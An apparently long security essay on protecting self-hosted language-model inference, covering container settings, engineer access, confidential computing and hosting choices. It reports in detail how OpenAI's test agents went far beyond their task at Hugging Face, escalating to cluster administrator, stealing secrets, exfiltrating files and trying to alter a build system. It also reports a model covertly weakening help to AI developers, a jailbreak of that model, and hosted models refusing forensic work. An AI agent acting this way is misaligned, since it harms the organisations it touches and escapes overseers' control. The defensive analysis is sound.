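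Engineers lose some convenience because they can't install a debugging tool in a running container or fix a file by hand. They have to build a new container for each change. This matters little for a server whose job rarely changes, and each build produces a record of what changed.

Configuring one container carefully doesn't help much if an intruder can create another with looser settings. The cluster therefore needs an admission policy, which checks every request to create a container and rejects those with forbidden settings. Kubernetes comes with a "restricted" profile that bans running as root, privileged mode and host mounts. It doesn't cover the metadata service, outbound traffic or the rights of service accounts, so engineers have to restrict those separately. Containers that install drivers or attach disks will need exceptions, and the company should run these containers in a separate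 part of the cluster where few accounts can create anything.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) is the most detailed public record of an intruder using these permissions. OpenAI's test agents carried out the intrusion while looking for the answers to a hacking test. They got in through a container that processed datasets and did not serve a model, but like a model container, it opened files from strangers, ran in a production cluster and held credentials.

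Hugging Face's first statement, on 16 July, described two ways in which a malicious dataset had run code. The later account corrects this, as the security company Elastic explains. Only one of the two, a template, ran the agent's code. The other only read files. The dataset's configuration pointed to files on the machine, and the loading software returned their contents, including the container's environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts.

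Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) gives the fullest outside analysis of the incident, though Delinea sells access-control tools and so has a reason to see it as an access problem. It reports that the environment variables contained cloud keys and a database password. The loading software's list of permitted web addresses had already blocked the agent's attempts to reach the metadata service, but the list didn't apply to local files, so the agent requested those instead.

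Most of the damage happened on Saturday 11 July. The times below are in UTC and come from Delinea, Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which all draw on Hugging Face's timeline.

| Time | What the agent did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Read the container's service account token and began exploring the cluster | Kubernetes had put the token there by default |
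| 17:33 | Used temporary cloud credentials from outside the company | Containers could reach the metadata service, and nothing checked where the credentials were in use |
| 19:53 | Created privileged containers with the host's files mounted, and became root on nodes | A storage program's account could create containers anywhere, and no admission policy rejected these |
| 19:59 | Logged in to an internal database | The password never expired and was in an environment variable |
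| 20:23 to 21:32 | Read the cluster's secrets, including one object that held 136 keys | The agent had root on nodes and valid service account tokens |
| 21:23 | Joined the company's private network | One of the 136 keys could enrol new devices |
| 22:43 | Became administrator of two clusters within one second | Several clusters shared one credential, which had unlimited rights |

The agent got from the container to root in several steps. It obtained the credentials of the machine it was on from the metadata service and used them to log in to the cluster as that machine. It then used a documented Kubernetes feature to request tokens, valid for 24 hours, belonging to the program that attaches storage disks to containers. That program's account could create containers across the whole cluster, so the agent created privileged ones. They spread to eleven nodes and restarted themselves, so deleting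 them would not have been enough, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*.

The agent used the 136 keys to get beyond that cluster. Hugging Face had given its internal service for connecting to clusters a single credential for many of them. It had also bound the service's account to `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything. Anyone who stole the credential became an administrator on every cluster with this setup, and the agent reached most of those clusters.

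The agent took about twelve and a half hours (Kaspersky rounds this up to 13) to go from first looking at the cluster to having administrator rights over two clusters. After getting in, it rarely needed another software flaw, because it used credentials it could read and permissions that Hugging Face had granted too widely.

### Reconciling the figures

Published figures differ, mostly because they count different things. Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 events and later about 17,600. Its interactive replay of the incident gives the exact total as 17,613, which matches the sum of the daily counts in noze's article. The company also sorted the actions into about 6,280 "clusters", which are groups of similar actions, not Kubernetes clusters.

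The intrusion's recorded actions span about four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, but according to trackr.live the agent was inside Hugging Face's systems for only about the last two and a half. By Delinea's count, only 271 of the actions, about 1.5% of the total, belonged to the phases in which the agent moved through the internal network. Most of the rest achieved nothing, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

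Noze says the agent reached 181 devices on the private network. Delinea and Kaspersky say it used one key to enroll its own devices 181 times. The second account is more likely, because the security company AuthMind reports that the key gave access to only 22 machines.

Another security company, Akeyless, says that about 700 agents ran code on 41 production servers and became root on at least one. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the agent became root on eleven nodes. The figures of 41 and eleven could both be right, because running code in a container on a server requires much less access than controlling the server. Hugging Face examined the nodes itself, so eleven is the better figure for how many it lost control of.

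### What the agent touched

According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appear to contain test problems and solutions. The agent also read some records of searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets, hosted applications or packages, and its published container images and packages still matched their expected hashes.

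The agent obtained write access to a small number of the company's internal code repositories and proposed a change aimed at its software build system. Rules on what that system may run blocked the attempt, and nothing the agent wrote reached a released product. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly warns against reading "no unauthorized package shipped" as proof that nobody had write access.

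The agent also copied files out. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 544 objects that the agent stored in two public repositories on 11 and 12 July, including its own tools and files from the systems it had entered. This is compatible with Hugging Face's finding of no bulk extraction, which concerns the internal database, where the company's logs show reads but no writes.

These findings come mainly from the victim's own investigation, for which it used an open-weight model on its own machines. Noze pointed out in July that no independent forensic report had confirmed them.

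### What stopped the agent and what didn't

Several limits held throughout. The main production database accepted connections only from certain addresses, and the agent's two attempts to reach it timed out. The cloud account rejected every change the agent asked about, and another system rejected 84 requests involving stored credentials and cluster keys. The agent may not have meant to go further with its destructive cloud requests, because it marked them as dry runs, which test whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out. If a thief had sent the same requests as real commands, the cloud account would have rejected them too.

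Detection worked less well. Hugging Face's monitoring software connected the signs of an attack but rated the alert too low to call the staff on duty. The company eventually noticed and cut off access. Until then, the fixed limits contained the damage without relying on staff to respond over a weekend.

Delinea considers blocking the metadata service the most effective single fix, and Hugging Face has since blocked it for all its containers. Blocking it earlier would have kept the agent from getting the machine credentials it needed to reach root. An admission policy would have stopped the agent at the next stage by rejecting the privileged containers. Neither measure would have protected the database password, because the agent had read it from a file before it could run any code. To protect the password, the company would have had to keep it out of the environment variables or use one that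 expired quickly.

Encrypting the secrets on disk wouldn't have helped either, because Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it (trackr.live), and the agent had such accounts. A better defense is to store fewer secrets together and give each program access only to its own. If each of the 136 keys had been in a separate object with separate permissions, an ordinary program's account would have exposed only one key. An administrator could still have read them all, so the shared administrator credential was the more serious mistake.

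One of the stolen secrets was a private key for signing identity tokens, which the agent used to issue valid tokens to itself. Hugging Face saw these tokens used only to read the agent's own private datasets, and it replaced the key. For a company that signs its approved models, the theft of the model-signing key would be worse, because every server would accept an altered model signed with it. The company should keep that key outside the cluster, in a signing service that never releases it. The service should also check what it signs, because otherwise an intruder could have it sign an altered model without stealing the key.

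The clean-up took far more work than these settings would have. Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agent had never entered, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch. It had to assume that any credential could have been compromised, because when credentials are shared, there is no way to tell from them who used them or where.

A human attacker could have followed the same path, but probably couldn't have tried thousands of things over a weekend. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Companies often leave a minor fault unfixed because it is harmless unless an attacker combines it with several others. That is now a weaker reason to wait, because an AI agent can search for those combinations with little effort.

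### Flaws in the software that connects graphics cards

Tight settings depend on sound host software, which for model containers includes the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In May 2025 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, at a hacking competition in Berlin. NVIDIA published a fix in July. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 in its entry *CVE-2025-23266*.

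Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how a malicious container image could run code as root on the host. When a container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs a helper program on the host, with high privileges, to connect the graphics card. The helper accepted environment variables from the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts. A malicious image could set one of these variables to make the helper load the attacker's code.

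Most of the tight settings in the table wouldn't have prevented this, because they restrict programs inside the container, while the helper runs outside it and before the server has started. Operators can fix the flaw by upgrading the toolkit to version 1.17.8 or later, or turn off the helper until they can upgrade. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before, CVE-2024-0132, which also gave a container control of its host.

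The attacker has to get the victim to run a malicious image, so an intruder who has broken into a running server would also need permission to create containers or to change the images the company uses. Wiz considers the danger greatest at cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared machines. It is smaller for a company that runs only images it has built and checked. In an assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, CISA listed no known exploitation three days after NVIDIA's announcement, but said that a successful attack gives total control.

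### Virtual machines and dedicated nodes

Wiz concludes that containers shouldn't be the only barrier between untrusted programs, and recommends adding a stronger one such as a virtual machine. If the contract assistant's container ran inside a virtual machine with its own kernel, driver and toolkit, an attacker who escaped through the toolkit would control only that virtual machine. The attacker would need a second flaw, in the software that separates virtual machines, to reach anything else on the computer.

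A dedicated node does much the same thing more simply. The company reserves a whole machine for one model or group of models, so an intruder who takes over the host finds no other programs there. But the intruder can still use the host's credentials and network connection.

The main drawback of both dedicated machines and virtual machines is idle hardware. If the company reserves a machine with eight graphics cards for a contract assistant that needs two, six expensive cards sit unused. Virtual machines waste less, because engineers can give two cards to one and six to another. But a virtual machine usually takes whole cards, so a small model may occupy a card it barely uses. Each virtual machine also reserves memory for its own operating system, takes longer to start than a container and needs its own driver updates.

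Companies can avoid most of this waste by grouping programs according to how far they trust them and keeping the groups separate. Four approved assistants that each need two cards could share the eight-card machine in ordinary containers with tight settings. Programs should have a virtual machine or node of their own if they handle untrusted code or files, such as a tool that converts pickles, an agent that runs the code it writes, or a model that an engineer has just downloaded to try out. The container at Hugging Face belonged in this group, and Kaspersky criticises the company for running it without a sandbox, an isolated environment for code that might be harmful. Models that serve different outside customers should also be kept apart, since an escape from one container could expose every customer's data.

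A virtual machine alone would probably not have stopped the agent at Hugging Face. The agent would still have read the password in the environment variables. If the virtual machine could reach the metadata service, the agent could also have obtained cloud credentials and asked the cluster to create a privileged container somewhere else. Stronger isolation protects against flaws in the kernel and the toolkit, but it doesn't remove permissions that the company has granted. Blocking the metadata service, removing unused tokens and rejecting privileged containers require almost no extra hardware, so a company should do these first and then pay for separate machines where it has to run something it doesn't trust.

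## Which engineers should be able to reach production inference

The agent at Hugging Face did most of its damage with credentials that belonged to programs. Engineers hold similar and often more powerful credentials because someone has to be able to repair the system. The people who wrote the configuration for the contract assistant's container can also loosen it, however strict the company makes it.

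Many engineers who run live services think they need direct access to the servers. A model can slow down or fail for reasons that no dashboard shows, such as a stalled worker process. The quickest way to find the cause is often to open a shell, a command line on the server. If hundreds of employees are waiting for answers, asking for permission first makes them wait longer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's system for running AI models on servers, notes that cloud administrators can generally use highly privileged access during outages.

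Others think nobody should have standing access to live weights, prompts or server shells. They accept that engineers need access to make repairs, but want each permission to end when the repair is done. Apple argues that even with a well-designed login, a company will struggle to enforce limits on what an administrator does once inside. Someone backing up a live server during an outage might copy users' data by accident, and ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials because those credentials give access to so much. VentureBeat points out that insiders could also misuse their access on purpose.

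In October 2026, intruders may have obtained SSH keys to customers' machines from Brev, NVIDIA's cloud development platform. An SSH key lets its holder log in to a machine remotely. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, the unauthorised activity lasted from 4 to 20 October. NVIDIA replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse. If each key had expired after an hour, a stolen one would soon have been useless, although an intruder who stayed for 16 days could have copied new keys as they were issued.

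### What full access allows

An engineer with a shell and administrator rights on the contract assistant's servers could do at least four things:

- **Read prompts and answers.** The server needs the plain text to produce an answer, so the text is in its memory and often in its logs. A study by the security firm Dragos found that several resellers of AI services could view and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging features, as Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports.
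- **Replace the weights or an adapter.** A signature check at loading would catch this, unless the engineer can also use the signing key or turn off the check.
- **Change the system prompt.** This is the set of instructions that the company's application puts ahead of every conversation. It is usually stored with the application's settings, so changing it leaves the model bundle's hashes intact.
- **Switch off the logs.** This would hide any of the other changes.

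The system prompt takes the least skill to change. An engineer who knows nothing about neural networks could make the assistant describe a favoured supplier's terms as standard by adding one sentence.

### The change to Grok's prompt

The best-known case of an unauthorised prompt change happened at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

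xAI did not name the person or explain how they got around the review. Newsday (2025) reports that it was an employee. Grok also blamed a "rogue employee" when a user asked, but a chatbot has no way of knowing who edited its prompt, so its answer isn't evidence.

It was the second such incident in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). Any changes xAI made after February still left a way to bypass the review.

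After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Of these, only the checks would prevent a repeat. In July 2025 Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found that prompt text blamed for later Grok posts had never appeared in the published prompt history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and he advised making it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. A company's internal record of its prompts can also end up incomplete if engineers have to remember to update it.

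Grok was a closed model run by its own developer, but the same edit would work on an open-weight model because the system prompt is separate from the weights. People would take longer to notice such an edit in the contract assistant. Grok's answers were public and bizarre, and users were sharing them within a day. If the contract assistant began to leave out one supplier's penalty clauses, a few dozen employees might see the answers, and none would have a reason to be suspicious.

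### Dividing the power to change a model

To keep one person from making such a change alone, a company can split the work into three roles. An approver decides which models, adapters and prompts may go live. A deployer prepares a release and submits it. An operator keeps the servers running and can restart them or return to an earlier approved release, but can't introduce anything new. RAND recommends role-based limits on access to weights, and the same limits make sense for prompts and log settings. In a small team, one person can fill two roles as long as nobody approves their own changes.

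The company then needs a pipeline, an automated program that puts approved changes into production. An engineer proposes a change to a file, a second engineer reviews it, and the pipeline tests the result, signs it, copies it to the servers and records what it did. The tests matter because a reviewer can't always predict what a sentence in a prompt will do. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok did so in July 2025 after a change to its instructions, and that xAI removed one of the instructions.

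A review process has little value if engineers can also edit the live prompt directly. Only the pipeline's account should therefore be able to write to the live system, and the company can test this by asking an engineer to try writing to it. Changes to the pipeline's own rules also need review, because an intruder can misuse the pipeline, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

### Temporary access, emergencies and logs

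Some repairs still need shell access. With task-limited access, the engineer asks to run specific commands on a specific server for a fixed period, and gives a reason. If someone approves the request, the system issues a credential that expires at the end of that period, so nobody has to remember to revoke it. The permission should also be narrow, because an attack can happen before it expires.

Two-person approval means that the person who requests an action cannot also approve it. It is most useful for actions that could expose prompts or change the model's answers. Requiring it for every restart would slow down repairs.

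A company can keep an emergency account for times when approvers are asleep or the approval system fails. The engineer on duty can use it immediately, without approval. Using it sends an alert to somebody outside the engineering team, the access expires after about an hour, and another person reviews the session the next working day. The alert has to call a person every time, which Hugging Face's alert did not do in July. The company should also count how often engineers use the account, because weekly use would make it standing access again.

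Every command an engineer types should go straight to a separate log that the server's accounts can add to but not edit. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a hash of the previous one. If somebody deletes entry 500, the hash in entry 501 no longer matches the entry before it. An administrator with full control of the log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the system should send the newest hash somewhere else every few minutes. It should also raise an alarm when a server stops sending entries, in case an engineer has switched logging off.

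These logs should record what engineers do and as little as possible of what employees ask. They won't stop an engineer from reading a prompt during an approved session, but the engineer will know that a colleague can see afterwards that they read it.

### One repair from start to finish

In this example, the contract assistant becomes slow on a Tuesday afternoon, the day after an upgrade. The times are invented, but the steps are typical.

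| Time | What happens | What limits the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | An alert tells the operator that answers are taking 40 seconds instead of 4 | The dashboard shows timings and memory use, but no prompts |
| 14:10 | The operator restarts one server, which soon slows down again | Operators may restart servers without approval |
| 14:20 | The operator tries to restore the previous release | The pipeline refuses, because that release has a known security flaw |
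| 14:25 | The operator takes one server out of service, restarts it and requests a shell on it for 45 minutes | The server has no employees' prompts in memory |
| 14:32 | An engineer from another team checks the dashboard, sees the delay and approves | The operator can't approve the request |
| 14:33 | The operator logs in and sends the server invented questions | The credential works only on this server, until 15:18 |
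| 14:50 | The operator finds that the upgrade lets each conversation reserve far more memory, so most requests have to wait | The protected log records every command |
| 15:00 | The operator proposes lowering one setting | The shell gives no access to the live servers |
| 15:15 | A second engineer has approved the change, and the pipeline has tested it and put it into production | Only the pipeline can change the live setting |

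The repair took 70 minutes, including 7 spent waiting for the shell and 15 on the review and tests at the end. An engineer with standing access would have finished about 20 minutes sooner, but could also have changed anything else on any server. Another 20 minutes of slow answers is acceptable for an assistant that answers questions about contracts, but it could be too long for a model that handles emergency calls. In that case, the operator should use the emergency account.

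### When a second approver adds little

The approver in this example looked at the dashboard and saw the slowdown. If they had only read the request, both people would have relied on the same statement, and a false one would have misled both.

A second approver adds less protection when both approvers rely on the same fault report. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 bad requests come with a forged report that convinces anyone who relies on it. The other 80 contain a visible mistake, which each approver catches nine times out of ten. One approver lets through the 20 forgeries and 8 of the others, or 28 in all. A second approver who reads the same report catches most of those 8 but none of the forgeries, so about 21 still get through. If the two approvers' errors were independent, only about 8 would get through (28% of 28%).

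The second approver should therefore check the request against a source the requester doesn't control, for example by looking at the dashboard or calling the employee who reported the fault. They should also read the change itself instead of a description. This is particularly important when an AI agent writes both the change and the summary, because two engineers who read only the summary are both relying on the agent's account.

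An attacker with several engineers' login tokens, like the one at LiteLLM, could also make a request under one name and approve it under another. To prevent this, the company can require approvers to touch a physical security key for each approval, which a thief with a copied token can't do.

### Encrypting memory against the operator

Even with these controls, someone has to administer the approval system and the underlying machines. Confidential computing reduces that person's power by running the model in a protected virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the host's administrator can't read. Recent NVIDIA graphics cards extend this protection to the data they process.

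Encryption alone wouldn't tell an employee's application whether the protected machine was running the approved software. For this it needs attestation, a signed report from the hardware on what has been loaded. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the process:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA puts a private signing key into each graphics card, where software can't read it.
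2. When the protected machine starts, the card and the processor each produce signed measurements of their state.
3. A verification service compares these with known good values.
4. If they match, the machine receives its secrets, such as the key needed to decrypt a model.

The check usually runs once, at startup, so it doesn't delay each request. NVIDIA measured inference at up to 98% of normal speed with the protection on, though it was testing its own product.

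Attestation can also protect a public model's weights from tampering. If the company includes the model's hashes in the measurements, an engineer who swaps the model changes the attestation result, and the application can refuse to send prompts to the swapped model.

The person who runs the servers shouldn't also judge the attestation result. NEAR AI, which sells access to open-weight models in protected machines, calls combining these roles circular in an article on attestation, and describes adding an independent check by Intel. Inside a single company, the security team could run the verification service while the infrastructure team runs the servers.

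### A system without an administrator's shell

A company using confidential computing can still install a remote shell inside the protected machine, and an engineer who logged in that way could read everything. Apple built Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too complex for an iPhone or Mac, without remote login or debugging tools. Its servers run only code that Apple has signed in advance and can't load extra software while running, so staff can't open a way in during an outage.

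Engineers get a fixed set of measurements instead. The system has no general logging feature, so a change can't accidentally start recording prompts. Each server deletes a user's data after sending the answer, and restarting the server destroys the keys to anything left on its disk.

A user's device checks the server before sending anything. Apple publishes the measurements of its software in a public, append-only log, and the device encrypts each request so that only servers running software on that list can read it. Outside researchers can inspect the software. Only a small group of servers can read each request, and the system that chooses the group doesn't know who the user is. An attacker who took over one server would get a small share of the requests and couldn't target particular users.

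Apple later extended the design to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA graphics cards and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company supplements confidential computing there with a ledger of every machine in the system. For the most sensitive components, Apple also requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent makers.

These are Apple's descriptions of its own product, and few companies could build anything like it. But an ordinary company can copy some of the decisions, such as leaving the shell and debugging tools out of the contract assistant's container. It can also limit logs to fixed fields, such as the time, the length of the question and the error code, without recording the question itself.

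### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that in November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's protected inference servers. The attacker could have watched requests being processed there on 8 November, including requests in confidential mode, which is supposed to keep prompts private even from NEAR AI. The hardware protected the memory from anyone outside the machine, but SGLang ran inside it and has to read prompts to answer them.

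Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, traces the attack to an administrative interface in SGLang that installs new weights while the server is running and can execute data it receives as code. The interface is supposed to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. The company's proxy should still have blocked outsiders, but a second flaw let the attacker's request through.

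Attestation couldn't have prevented this. The server was running the flawed software that NEAR AI had published, so an accurate attestation would have matched. A check at startup also wouldn't detect weights that someone installed later through the same interface.

Publishing the software let outsiders review it, but this helped less than it could have. The app developer teemoon had been reviewing NEAR AI's releases voluntarily. According to Miller, teemoon pointed out in August that these interfaces needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. NEAR AI still didn't set a password, and teemoon missed the two flaws that the attacker combined.

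The attacker moved from that server to other systems and downloaded account details of about 100 users. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that were not running in protected machines, and logs exposed two customers' access keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had reached stored conversations or files in its Private Chat product. It has since fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials. According to The Hacker News, NEAR AI hasn't said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the affected server.

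The missing password was an ordinary mistake, and setting one would have blocked this route. Apple's approach is stronger because it has no feature for loading new code into a running server. A company that uses SGLang or vLLM can approximate this if its proxy rejects every administrative request and it changes models only by starting a new container.

Protection can also fail because nobody turned it on. At Phala, another provider of confidential inference, an attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard. Miller reports that the server they reached was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the hardware wasn't protecting it. An application that required a valid attestation before sending prompts should have detected this.

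### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, broke the hardware protection that the NEAR AI attacker left intact. They placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

The board records data on its way to and from memory. The processor encrypts this data, but a given value at a given memory address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers could watch for repeats while the processor signed an attestation, work out which values it was using, and derive the secret signing key from them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this worked even on fully updated machines that Intel's system rated as trusted.

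An attacker with an Intel key could sign a false attestation for any software on any machine. They could also present an NVIDIA card's attestation from a different computer as their own. A user would see a valid report while the model ran with no protection.

The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An engineer working remotely can't carry it out, but a technician in the company's own server room might be able to. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on current processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

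They suggest accepting attestations only from processors known to be in secure places. This is easy for a company that owns its servers, since it knows which ones it bought. The restriction would block a forgery made with a key from somebody else's machine, but not one made with a key that a technician extracted from one of the company's own servers. To guard against that, the company needs the badge systems, guards and cameras that RAND includes among its controls on weights. It should also avoid giving administrator rights on those servers to the people who can open their cabinets.

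### Repairs that need the real prompts

The best argument for giving engineers direct access is that some faults depend on what a user entered. For example, one supplier's contract might make the assistant return an empty answer every time. The dashboard would show only that the request failed, and made-up test questions wouldn't reproduce the fault.

The simplest solution is to ask the employee who reported the fault to send in the question and the contract. An engineer with permission to read that contract can then repeat the request on a test server. If nobody has reported the fault, the company can, with two people's approval, record only the failed requests for a day and delete them after the repair. Apple doesn't allow even this, because its system must never keep users' data for debugging. That rule is sensible for a service that handles strangers' private messages, but a company repairing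 its own contract assistant can usually accept a narrow exception.

Confidential computing makes most sense when the people running the machines shouldn't see the prompts at all, for example because they work for an outside host or the documents concern staff pay. Otherwise, a company gains more from removing standing access first. A team of two engineers can't always find an approver at night, but it can give each engineer an everyday account and an emergency account that alerts their manager whenever they use it.

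## Whether to host the model in controlled infrastructure or leave it to a provider

A team of two engineers could avoid most of this work by paying a provider to run the model. But the provider would then have the powers that the team has been trying to limit among its own colleagues, such as reading prompts and changing the model.

A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, use a closed model such as Claude, use an open-weight model hosted by a cloud company, or let employees run models on their own laptops. Companies often consider only the first two options, and some employees run models on their laptops without telling anyone.

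### Four places to run a model

| Arrangement | Who can read prompts | Who can change the model | Who patches the software | Who can withdraw the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop or unmanaged server | Its user, and anyone who gets into the machine | The same people | The user, if they remember | Nobody outside, but it stops if the machine breaks |
| Controlled infrastructure | Administrators, within limits the company sets | People and programs the company has authorised | The company's engineers | The company, or the owner of any machines it rents |
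| Open-weight model hosted by a cloud company | The cloud company, within its contract | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, though the customer can run the same model elsewhere |
| Closed model through its maker's interface | The maker, within its contract | The maker | The maker | The maker, or a government that can give it orders |

When a model runs on a laptop, prompts stay on the device, but the security team may not know the model exists, so nobody checks its signature or updates its software. This setup is fine for an engineer trying out a model on public documents, but too risky for the contract assistant.

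A customer of a cloud-hosted open-weight model receives only the model's answers, so it can't check the weights. Microsoft scans "high-visibility" models in its Azure AI Foundry catalogue, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. Less popular models probably get less attention. The host also chooses the inference software and may compress the weights, so the same model may behave differently at two hosts.

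A company may also use a hosted open-weight model without choosing one. Resilient Cyber cites an Axios report that Microsoft was exploring a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, hosted on Microsoft's own cloud, as a cheaper option in its Copilot assistant.

### What a company gains by running the model itself

Hosting the model on controlled infrastructure keeps the contract assistant's prompts, which contain confidential contracts, on machines the company governs. A provider can promise to delete prompts quickly, but its terms can change from one model to the next. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy carried "real costs" with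 customers.

A government can also demand data from a provider. Entrepreneur cites the American CLOUD Act, under which a provider subject to US law may have to disclose customers' data wherever its servers are. A company that rents machines from an American cloud company still faces some of this risk, though less if it encrypts its storage with its own keys.

Hosting the model itself also lets a company keep the exact version it tested. If a provider updates a model, the customer may have to rerun hundreds of test cases to find out what changed. *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* (Provos, 2026) argues that this makes a closed model unsafe to build a live system on, even if its maker acts in good faith.

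His main example is also Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic disclosed in a technical document that the model would give weaker help to people developing advanced language models, without telling them when it did. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic then began sending such requests to a less powerful model and telling the user.

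Questions about supplier contracts would almost certainly never have triggered this limit. But a customer could not detect it from the answers, so Provos kept Fable 5 away from his important code. A company running its own model can at least check that the weights and instructions are the ones it approved.

An organization that hosts the model on its own servers can list the people who can read prompts there and give them access for one task at a time. Customers rarely see an equivalent list from a provider.

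### The models that went offline in June 2026

Two closed models became unavailable overnight in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

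The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same flaws.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The gap was about 18 days, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds to two weeks and DW rounds to about three. Customers who bought the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost access too. Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but stopped more harmless requests during routine coding.

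The shutdown probably did little direct damage. Few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been available, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But it could happen again, because the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls, according to Silicon Sands News, a newsletter for investors and executives. DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Kahn adds that in March the Pentagon had barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on government contracts, a decision Anthropic is challenging in court.

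Governments can also restrict open-weight models. Silicon Sands News cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. A company that had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep running it, but might not get the next version.

A company's own service can also fail for ordinary reasons. If a graphics card breaks, a small team with no spare may take longer to restore the contract assistant than a provider would.

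### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2

When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, the safeguards on the closed, hosted models it tried first blocked its requests to analyse the log of the intruder's actions. The requests contained real attack commands and code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. The attack data, including credentials, stayed inside Hugging Face.

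Hugging Face did not name the hosted models it had tried, as The Stack notes, so outsiders can't tell whether another provider would have allowed the work. It also says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

A cloud company hosting GLM-5.2 might also have accepted the requests, since the refusals came from safeguards that other providers had added. Local hosting's only unique advantage was keeping the stolen credentials away from yet another company. Closed developers offer less restricted models to approved defenders, but Anthropic's, Mythos 5, was one of the two models that went offline in June.

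Hugging Face already had the machines and the staff to run a large model. A company that first had to buy graphics cards during a break-in would lose far more time than it saved. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose and vet a model before they need it. They should also keep that model on a machine outside the main cluster, because otherwise an intruder could tamper with the investigation.

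### What the company has to supply in return

People who prefer a provider point to the work that self-hosting involves. Silicon Sands News lists patching, security reviews, testing, spare graphics processors and specialist staff among the running costs of a "free" model. A provider can spread these costs over thousands of customers.

Monitoring alone is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so having one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. Even if the contract assistant only needs to work during office hours, attacks can happen at any time. The agent at Hugging Face moved through several clusters over a weekend. A company can instead have an alert call someone at home, which takes fewer people but depends on a reliable alert and a person who knows what to do.

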